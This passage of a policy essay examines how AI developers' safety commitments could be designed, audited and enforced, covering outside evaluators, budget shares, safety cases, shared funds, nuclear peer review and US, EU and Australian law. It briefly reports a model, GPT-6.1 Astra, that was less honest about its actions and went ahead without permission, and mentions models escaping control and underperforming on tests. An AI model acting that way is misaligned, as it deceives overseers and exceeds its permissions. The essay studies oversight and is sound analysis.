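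The evaluators' access still falls well short of an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to people OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

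Mowshowitz's objection is more serious for anyone hoping evaluators will hold companies to their pledges, because none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Some of this scrutiny would probably have happened without the September promises. In March, before the summer's incidents, METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents, according to METR's list of its work. It had already reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025.

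METR, an outside group with good access to Anthropic, reviewed the company's progress in November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic said the review had begun before its promise on embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The year METR studied included the training freeze, the staff moves and the summer pauses. These were real sacrifices for safety, but they did not stop Anthropic's research from speeding up.

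### The Accord's first deadlines

Anthropic and OpenAI both cited the White House Accord when they announced their evaluators, and Anthropic also cited its own earlier promises. The other signatories showed less progress. When the Associated Press asked about it in October for an article carried by KSL, Google pointed to its existing testing and its work on common norms. Meta said it had updated its standards for training and releasing its most capable models and was refining how its board is organised. Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) didn't respond. The White House did not directly explain how it would monitor compliance.

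The December meeting made the timetable firmer. CNA reported that the companies set dates for internal teams, auditors and board reviews, and agreed to announce by 31 December how they would introduce controls to keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter. Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun most of the work covered by the deadline for hiring an auditor.

### Safety staff who left OpenAI

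OpenAI lost some of its safety staff while it was arranging access for outsiders. In October, three researchers said the company had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI answered that they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". David Robinson, a leader on its safety team who had recently resigned, told the Associated Press that self-policing was no substitute for law.

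Four departures barely change a headcount, and outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is right. But according to Mowshowitz, all three researchers had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, although Altman had promised much more.

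The dismissals may also make the new evaluations less useful. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over sharing information may be reluctant to talk. Under Apollo's terms, if someone OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before discussing anything of substance.

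## Writing commitments that reach neglected areas

After the incidents of 2026, companies assigned people and chips to the safety problems that had just embarrassed them. Problems that haven't yet caused a public failure need to get funding another way, and companies could provide it by wording their commitments differently. A company could commit to reserving part of its budget for safety, publishing what each area of safety work receives, showing that its models are safe enough, or letting outsiders choose what to investigate.

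Multi-agent safety, which deals with harm from interactions between AI systems, is a good test of these designs because Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it.

### Reserving a share of the budget

The best-known proposal for reserving a share of research budgets is in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic used 6% of its research computing power for safety in the week it measured. If money is divided roughly as computing power is, a third would be more than five times that share.

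A commitment set as a share of each year's budget grows with the company, unlike OpenAI's failed promise of a fifth of the chips it had secured by July 2023. It also ties safety spending to capability spending, because a lab that has promised one third to safety must spend another $1 on it for every $2 it adds to capability research. In Gan's model of the race, labs that put 25% of their computing power into safety put the other 75% into capability research. A one-third promise would have required them to cut capability research to 50% or raise safety further.

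Deciding what counts as safety is difficult. Delaney and colleagues note that no clear boundary separates safety research from research that makes models more capable, and "ethical use" is even broader.

Suppose a lab has a research budget of $3 billion and spends $180 million of it, or 6%, on work it calls safety. It spends another $850 million on training models with human feedback, making their answers more reliable, and protecting customers' data, and has always counted this work as product development. If it reclassifies those projects as safety, its safety spending rises to $1.03 billion, just over a third of the budget, even though its staff are doing the same work as before.

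An auditor could catch this by applying the same definition to the year before the promise. The lab was already spending $1.03 billion under the broad definition, so the promise required no additional spending, whereas under the narrow definition it still needs another $820 million. But a definition narrow enough to exclude everything with commercial value would also exclude some very useful work, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests.

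Even a lab that counted honestly could spend the whole third on popular topics. If its spending were distributed like the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, human feedback and interpretability would get more than 60% of the money and multi-agent safety would get none. Separate minimums for named areas would prevent this. If the lab spent $1 billion a year on safety, a 3% minimum would reserve $30 million for multi-agent safety, enough for 30 people at the $1 million each assumed earlier.

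There may not be 30 suitable people to hire. A lab that has to spend the money anyway will be tempted to give the title to engineers who were already building products that use several agents. Giving the unspent money to outside researchers would probably be better. At the Alignment Project's usual grant sizes, $10 million would pay for between seven and 150 projects.

Minimums also go out of date. A list written in 2024 might well have reserved money for model organisms of misalignment, which Anthropic has since found its own reasons to build. Spending on one area can also create a need for spending on another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports studies in which training that improved one property of a model consistently made others worse. For example, gains in privacy reduced fairness. A company that had to meet a minimum for privacy might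 therefore need to spend more on fairness.

Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to particular companies or to their place in the supply chain. A minimum for multi-agent safety makes sense for a developer that runs thousands of agents, but very little sense for one that sells an image generator. So a few minimums that expire after two years unless the company renews them seem more promising than a long, permanent list.

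### Publishing where the money goes

A company could instead promise to publish how many people and how much computing power and money each area of safety receives. This wouldn't oblige it to spend more, but it might make giving nothing to an important area harder for managers to defend, and it might show outside funders where their money could do the most good.

No frontier developer is known to have published a breakdown of this kind in a stock-market filing or company report. US accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research costs, but not the share spent on safety. Anthropic's 6% is the closest figure available, but it isn't broken down by safety area.

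The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. According to Stanford HAI, the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. It also reports large gaps in what companies disclose about computing power. The 2025 edition asked new questions and graded new companies, which may explain part of the fall.

Companies have a commercial reason for their silence. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic regards information about its computing power and training as sensitive. But a company can publish percentages without publishing totals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported one such figure, OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring, and a competitor can't work out the size of OpenAI's data centres from it.

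A company can easily make its published figures look better than they should. It can measure a week when the safety team happens to be running a large experiment, count one researcher under three headings, or change the categories every year so that nobody can follow a trend. Fixed definitions, full-year averages and restated figures for earlier years would prevent most of this, provided an auditor could see the underlying records.

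A recent disclosure by OpenAI shows why the records matter. The company published how its models had improved on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, hoping to contribute to a common yardstick. The figures come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders can't verify them, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom (*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such figures are hard to compare between labs. Safety spending would be even harder to compare, because labs would also have to agree on what counts as safety.

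Accurate figures still wouldn't show what a pledge had changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did for each commitment and whether they acted differently because of it. But a company assessing itself would naturally credit the pledge with plans it already had. To help correct for this, the company could give an auditor its existing budget before signing. If it had planned to spend $5 million on multi-agent safety and then spent $12 million, the extra $7 million would be much better evidence of the pledge's effect than anything now available, though other events in those six months could still explain some of the increase.

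### Promising to show that a model is safe enough

A lab can spend a third of its budget on safety, publish every figure and still release a dangerous model. An outcome pledge addresses the danger directly, but outsiders need a way to check whether the company has kept it. One way is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Anthropic took this definition from the UK's AI Safety Institute when it sketched possible safety cases for its own models.

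Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have a long history in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI and argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

The company decides how to spend its money, but the argument has to hold at its weakest point. Suppose a lab promises to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its models below 1%. It estimates the danger as follows:

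| Source of danger | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|
| People misusing a model | 0.3% |
| Thieves stealing the weights | 0.2% |
| A single model escaping control | 0.3% |
| Groups of agents causing harm together | 1.5% |
| Total | 2.3% |

Even if the lab eliminated misuse, theft and single-model escapes entirely, it would still be above 1%. It has to work on groups of agents, however little its researchers or customers care about them. But if the lab leaves groups of agents off the list, the total is 0.8%, and it has kept its promise without doing anything. (The figures are invented, and adding them up is only an approximation.)

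So a lot depends on whether the list is complete. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by a researcher who helped write such a case, describes a list of nine pathways to harm, each with a couple of pages of argument that the risk was low, and a few dozen small claims in support. A reader could check every claim and still not notice that a pathway was missing from the list.

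On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

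OpenAI's proposal gives several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, the power to veto a training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This changes incentives, because a research manager who skimped on safety could lose part of a bonus. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the technical guidelines call for heavy investment in the isolated environments where models train, as well as tamper-proof records and live monitoring.

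All of those managers work for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought the proposal would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full. But he wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that approval didn't depend on one level of management. He also worried about relying on a list of known risks, and doubted that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

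The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could follow them fully and still have no argument about what its models do after training. OpenAI has since gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews at each stage from training to public release and reports that the company's new requirements, including safety cases, slow its releases.

OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back. In tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. Mowshowitz noted that Sam Altman described the decision as fairly ordinary because users wouldn't have liked the model. If so, OpenAI's commercial interests and its safety rules both favored holding the model back. A better test of the rules would be a model that customers wanted but whose release the safety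 case couldn't support.

Outsiders can rely on a safety case only if someone independent can understand it and reject it. Anthropic expected that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages, and few people outside the labs have the expertise to find a flaw in one. Independent reviewers should also be able to require the company to address dangers it left out. Otherwise, they can check only the dangers the company has chosen to discuss.

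The criteria a safety case must meet also affect where companies spend on safety. According to InfoCom, OpenAI more recently proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability level. Under the proposal, the criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model. A company preparing to meet them would naturally spend on monitoring and have less reason to study problems that monitoring can't easily detect, such as harm caused by many agents that each behave acceptably.

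### Letting outsiders choose what to examine

External evaluators can reach a neglected area if they are free to look for it. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time. This is useful for multi-agent safety because a test of a single model can easily miss interactions between models.

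METR then ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, which tests before a public release can leave out. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The four competitors, which could have declined to take part, therefore accepted an outsider's choice of subject before the summer's incidents made such access a public issue.

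The newer arrangements at OpenAI give evaluators more access on narrower subjects. Each engagement begins with an agreed scope. According to Mowshowitz, METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and aren't "hired to do a specific job", as Boise State Public Radio reported.

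Infobae lists four conditions that Anthropic has set out for evaluators of its most advanced models: expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. The list doesn't include freedom to choose what to evaluate, though operational independence could be read to include it. Anthropic compares its system to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings.

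A company could satisfy a promise of outside evaluation by choosing a friendly evaluator, agreeing on a safe subject, and then doing nothing about the results. Several rules would make this harder:

- The evaluator spends at least a third of its time on subjects that it chooses after it has seen the company's systems.
- It publishes a list of the requests the company refused.
- It can interview staff in private, which METR has asked developers to allow, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.
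- The company answers each serious finding within 60 days, giving the people, money and date for a fix or its reasons for not making one.

Only the last rule connects an evaluation to a budget. The fractions and deadlines are suggestions, and a company might reasonably want more time for a fix that involves rebuilding its systems.

Some of this already exists in a weaker form. OpenAI can't remove a finding by Apollo Research just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

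Outside evaluators also neglect some problems. METR was set up to study dangerous abilities and loss of control, so when it can choose what to study, it is unlikely to choose bias or teenagers' dependence on chatbots. A company that wanted outsiders to find all the problems it neglects would need evaluators with different interests.

### What each design would require for multi-agent safety

The table applies the designs to a hypothetical lab that runs large numbers of agents.

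| Commitment | What the lab would have to do | How it could comply without helping | What would prevent this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved share | Spend 3% of its safety budget on harm from interacting agents | Count the engineers who help its agents cooperate on coding tasks | Outside experts decide which projects count, and some of the money goes to tests with other developers' agents |
| Published figures | Report the staff, money and computing power for this work every year, even if the answer is zero | Report a small number and leave it there | An auditor checks the records, and the lab explains any area with almost nothing |
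| Safety case | Argue, before release, that groups of its agents won't cause severe harm, including when they meet other companies' agents | Limit the argument to training, where the agents are isolated | Outside reviewers can add situations that the lab left out |
| Evaluator's choice | Let an evaluator run large groups of unreleased agents and read their messages to one another | Offer access to one model at a time | The evaluator publishes refused requests, and the lab must answer its findings |

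OpenAI already does some of this work. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape their test environment or contact agents they should be isolated from. This work could count toward a reserved share or support a safety case about training. But it tests whether OpenAI can keep its own agents apart, and nobody can keep those agents apart from everyone else's once customers deploy them on the open internet.

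The safety case would probably reach furthest into neglected areas, because it would cover agents in use and the lab couldn't satisfy it by spending a set amount. It is also the hardest to judge, since researchers have few established methods for predicting how thousands of agents will behave together. For now, a small budget reserved for developing those methods, with an evaluator who can see how the lab spends it, looks more achievable, and a lab could start both within months.

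### Who decides which areas matter most

All four designs need somebody to decide what is neglected and important. At present the company mostly decides, often by choosing the criteria. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met the criteria. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and handles it through other policies.

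These criteria make sense for deciding when to stop a release, but they work less well for deciding what to research. A danger that nobody knows how to measure doesn't meet them, so research on how to measure it may never be funded. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by adding research categories for dangers that don't yet qualify, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. Neither the research categories nor the qualifying ones included groups of interacting agents, though OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change that.

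Governments have a better claim to speak for the public, but their priorities also change. The 2023 White House pledges included bias and discrimination, but the first layer of the 2026 Accord doesn't list them among its threats.

Independent experts would also disagree, about both facts and values. Research can help settle factual disagreements, such as whether agents from different companies are likely to collude, so even someone who thinks the danger is small might support spending a little to find out. More research wouldn't settle disagreements about values, such as how to weigh harm to today's chatbot users against a small chance of a catastrophe.

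A panel's voting rule can matter as much as its members. Suppose five experts have $50 million to distribute. Four think multi-agent safety is a minor problem, and one thinks it is the most serious of all. If the panel funds only what a majority supports, multi-agent safety gets nothing. If each expert distributes $10 million separately, the fifth can give it up to $10 million. Individual allocation will fund some bad ideas, but the loss is limited, whereas a majority rule would mostly fund the areas that companies already favour.

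Finding independent experts for a panel is harder than choosing its voting rule. Many of the people who understand AI systems best work for the developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access to unreleased models. A panel could include some of these people and disclose their interests. The other seats could go to people from fields such as aviation safety or public health, who know less about AI but have no reason to protect a lab's research plans.

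## Getting competitors to pay for neglected work

A company that pays to solve a neglected problem may get only a small part of the benefit, so a pledge to do so may not be worth keeping even if it specifies an amount, an auditor and a deadline. Suppose a reliable method for predicting how large groups of AI agents behave would cost $30 million to develop. It would save each of five competing labs $20 million in incidents and delays, and the public would gain far more. A lab that paid for it alone would lose $10 million. If the five labs split the cost, each would pay $6 million and come out $14 million ahead, but each would do better still if the other four paid and it did not.

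The lab couldn't solve this by keeping the method secret, because its agents would still meet other companies' agents on the open internet. Rewording its own pledge wouldn't help either. A solution has to bring in the other labs or put them at a disadvantage if they stay out.

### A shared research fund

The industry already has a small fund of this kind. The four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum helped set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The technology investor Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the McGovern and Packard foundations also gave money. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at more than $10 million.

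Anthropic alone took in about $180 million a day in the third quarter, or $10 million roughly every 80 minutes. A single philanthropic grant can be much larger than the whole fund. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on $36 million from the funder Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

The fund has done better at choosing topics. After a first round of grants in 2024, it asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, that received more than $5 million in total. Judging by the titles, at least five of the projects concern biosecurity or cybersecurity, which the donors' own safety frameworks already cover.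 But two concern groups of agents: a project at the Institute for Decentralized AI on overseeing networks of agents, and one at the University of Toronto on the role of sanctions in regulating them. Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on this topic, so the fund did reach a neglected area, though with only about $450,000 per project.

The Forum was slow to announce the grants, though, doing so 11 months after the call for proposals closed in January 2025. The fund has also become less independent of its donors. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The companies' own Forum now manages the fund directly. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

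If companies contributed a fixed share of revenue, the fund would be bigger and more predictable. At a rate of 0.1%, Anthropic would have owed $33 million for the first nine months of 2026, about three times the fund's stated size. An independent panel could choose the research topics. Companies might cut their own research by as much as they paid in, but most probably have little multi-agent safety research to cut.

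A fund like this can pay for research, but it can't compensate a developer for delaying a model. In the earlier illustration, a one-month delay cost Anthropic about $270 million, which no research grant would cover.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Each of the five labs could promise to pay its $6 million on condition that the other four do the same. Then no lab risks paying alone, and a lab that refuses loses its $14 million gain. But this gives every lab a veto. A lab that expected only $4 million of benefit would refuse, and one that wanted better terms might hold out. If the promise took effect with four labs, each would pay $7.5 million and still benefit by more than it paid, but every lab would prefer to be the one that benefits without paying.

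The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, dealt with both problems. It took effect once at least 11 countries that together used two thirds of the chemicals had ratified it, so no small country could block it alone. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. A pledge among AI developers could similarly take effect once companies with two thirds of the industry's computing power had signed. Punishing companies that didn't sign would be harder, because companies that jointly refuse to deal with a competitor may be breaking antitrust law.

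Someone also has to confirm that the rivals have done their part. This is easy when they have promised money, since each company can pay into an account that releases the funds when the last payment arrives. Promises about staff or computing power need an auditor who applies the same definition of safety work to every company. A promise to slow down is the hardest to check, because rivals need to know about models that a company hasn't released.

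The wording should therefore name the companies that count as rivals and the outside body that decides whether they have complied. It should also require notice, perhaps 60 days, before a company withdraws. Anthropic's revised policy also makes its restraint depend on its competitors, but Anthropic itself judges whether it is far enough ahead of them.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a different voluntary arrangement. An intermediary would help labs share computing power, data or research results, and charge them a fee for each deal equal to the expected harm from the extra speed it gave them. The money would go to alignment research. Labs would join because using the intermediary would cost less than negotiating by themselves. Nobody has tried this, and it would begin by helping labs go faster. Kapelko finds that the design fails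 if too much of the research it funds also makes models more capable, and that a bigger intermediary would not fix this.

### Peer review in the nuclear industry

US nuclear companies make one another pay for safety through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. Joseph Rees described how it works in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant roughly every two years and rate it. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but at a private annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare.

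The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and charges higher premiums for poorly rated plants. Federal law also makes every operator contribute after a very costly accident at anyone's plant, up to well over $100 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

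Even so, INPO needed a strong regulator behind it. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the management did not improve enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

AI developers lack several of the conditions that helped INPO succeed:

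- Most nuclear companies in INPO's early years were local monopolies. They didn't compete for customers and could often recover safety costs through regulated prices, so they lost little by helping one another.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant that ignored INPO. No US agency has a comparable general power over AI models.
- Inspectors could compare plants using well-understood measures, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of how safely a lab runs.
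- Insurers had a defined set of plants and accidents to cover. An AI catastrophe could exceed what any insurer can pay, and there is no record from which to estimate its likelihood.

Insurance would also have to be very expensive to change a release decision. If a lab paid $100 million a year for cover and the best rating earned it a 20% discount, the rating would be worth $20 million. That might pay for a better monitoring system, but it wouldn't persuade an executive to accept a month's delay that costs $270 million. A law like the nuclear one, requiring every lab to contribute after a disaster at any of them, seems more promising than premiums. It would give labs a reason to inspect one another. Musk has already suggested that competing labs test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

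### Holding companies to what they told customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against some broken promises. US law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

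The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

Enforcement of this kind would make breaking a pledge more expensive, but it works much better for some pledges than others. A claim that a safeguard runs on every customer's conversations is specific, and a business might choose a model because of it. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power could be read in several ways, and probably few people subscribed to ChatGPT because of it. A company can also avoid enforcement by openly changing its promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

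The more serious problem is that companies may respond by promising less. A lawyer who expects the FTC to read a safety framework will replace "we will" with "we may", so that the company has no commitment to break. Privacy law had the same problem. To address it, California has since 2004 required websites that collect residents' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. Companies could no longer say nothing, but the law didn't require the policies to be protective, and many companies wrote policies that allowed them to do almost anything. To avoid the same result with AI safety, a law would have to specify some of what companies must promise.

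### What the laws make developers pay for

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to carry out certain activities, and safety spending follows from those requirements. None of these laws requires a developer to spend a given share of its budget on safety.

| Law | Work the developer must pay for | Areas it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, assess models, protect unreleased weights, report serious incidents, give staff a way to raise concerns | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI acting without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control, including in models used only inside the company |
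| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Much the same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Hire an outside auditor to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments | Whatever those commitments cover |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Test models, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report incidents. Signatories to the Code also use outside evaluators in many cases | The Code's four named dangers, plus other large-scale risks the company identifies |

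California's most useful addition is probably the requirement that developers assess models they use only internally. Customers never see this work, so developers get little commercial benefit from it.

Illinois requires audits, while California and New York rely more on what companies report about themselves. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration*, written after the Illinois legislature passed the bill but before the governor signed it, calls the audit requirement the first in the nation. But an auditor who checks a company against its own commitments will find few problems if the company committed to little. Like the FTC's powers, the audit therefore gives companies a reason to commit to less, unless another law sets a minimum for what the commitments contain.

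California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, more than a month's delay would cost.

These laws mostly cover the areas that companies' own frameworks already prioritise. They would cover multi-agent safety if a group of agents escaped its developer's control or carried out a cyberattack, but none reserves money for studying how agents from different companies interact. Unlike Gan's common rule, they also don't limit how fast companies develop AI.

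Australia plans to go further than the US states in some respects. In November 2026 its government announced that every frontier developer operating there would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, and that a new regulator would enforce these requirements. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet published draft legislation or decided which companies the rules would cover.

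### When a weak minimum makes a product less safe

A legal minimum for safety can backfire if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. The developer first brings the system to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

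In the simplest version of the model, revenue equals the product's level of safety. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each earns 0.5 from an additional unit of safety, whichever of them provides it. Each stops contributing at 0.25, where another unit would cost it 0.5, so the product's safety level is 0.5. The table, calculated from the model's formulas with the split kept equal, shows what happens when a regulator sets a minimum.

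| Minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With the minimum set at 0.49, the developer stops contributing, even though the product was already safer than that. It knows the specialist will have to make up any shortfall. The developer keeps its half of the revenue, while the specialist does all the work for almost no profit. If the minimum were much lower, the developer would keep contributing, because stopping would lose it too much revenue.

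With minimums on both companies, the product is twice as safe and both earn more. They could have agreed to this themselves, but each would have been tempted to do less than it promised, since it pays the whole cost of its own contribution and gets only half the revenue. The law makes the agreement credible, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

This result depends on the assumptions, however. Tsoy's model includes competition between the businesses that buy the AI and treats the cost of safety differently. In it, a minimum on either side raises investment in safety instead of backfiring. Strict minimums do reduce profits in this model, and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

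Neither model is about rival labs, and Tsoy's excludes catastrophes. Still, Laufer and colleagues give lawmakers good reason to be careful about regulating only the hospitals and banks that use AI. A hospital can test a chatbot's medical advice, but it can't find out whether the underlying model deceives its developer. The laws in California, New York and the EU put duties on the developer, so they are less likely to fail in this way.

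### Agreements that may break antitrust law

The law may allow competitors to agree to spend money on safety but not to agree to release weaker products or release them later. In a lawsuit filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other companies publicly agreed with it.

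The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. The companies may answer that similar public statements don't amount to an agreement. But if a court did find an agreement, safety would be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineers' society, which had banned competitive bidding because it thought price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

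A pooled research fund carries much less risk, because it doesn't limit what anyone sells. A US law from 1984 gives joint research some protection. Courts must weigh the research's benefits against any harm to competition, and companies that notify the government in advance face smaller damages if they lose. A promise to spend money if competitors do the same probably also carries less risk, but a promise to slow down if competitors do is riskier because it is close to the agreement that the plaintiffs allege.

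CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported that Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions. According to Fladgate, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while they lobby for new rules, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". A waiver would answer part of his concern if it covered only listed safety topics, expired after a year or two and required a government observer at every meeting. A law that sets the limit directly would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything.

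### Rules that favour the companies that write them

Ferguson also worries that established companies will write rules that keep competitors out. This worry has some basis, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $5 million audit would equal about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but 5% of the revenue of a company that takes in $100 million.

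Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that will test this concern, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that their model is FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. But a government agency supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

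According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of the plan, the authority would support outside testing, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. Some people in the industry fear that it will shut out competitors, especially developers that let anyone download their models.

Government involvement doesn't automatically solve this, because companies can't prepare for a test they haven't seen. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs were unhappy because the US government had not published its framework for evaluating models, though larger companies had reviewed it with officials.

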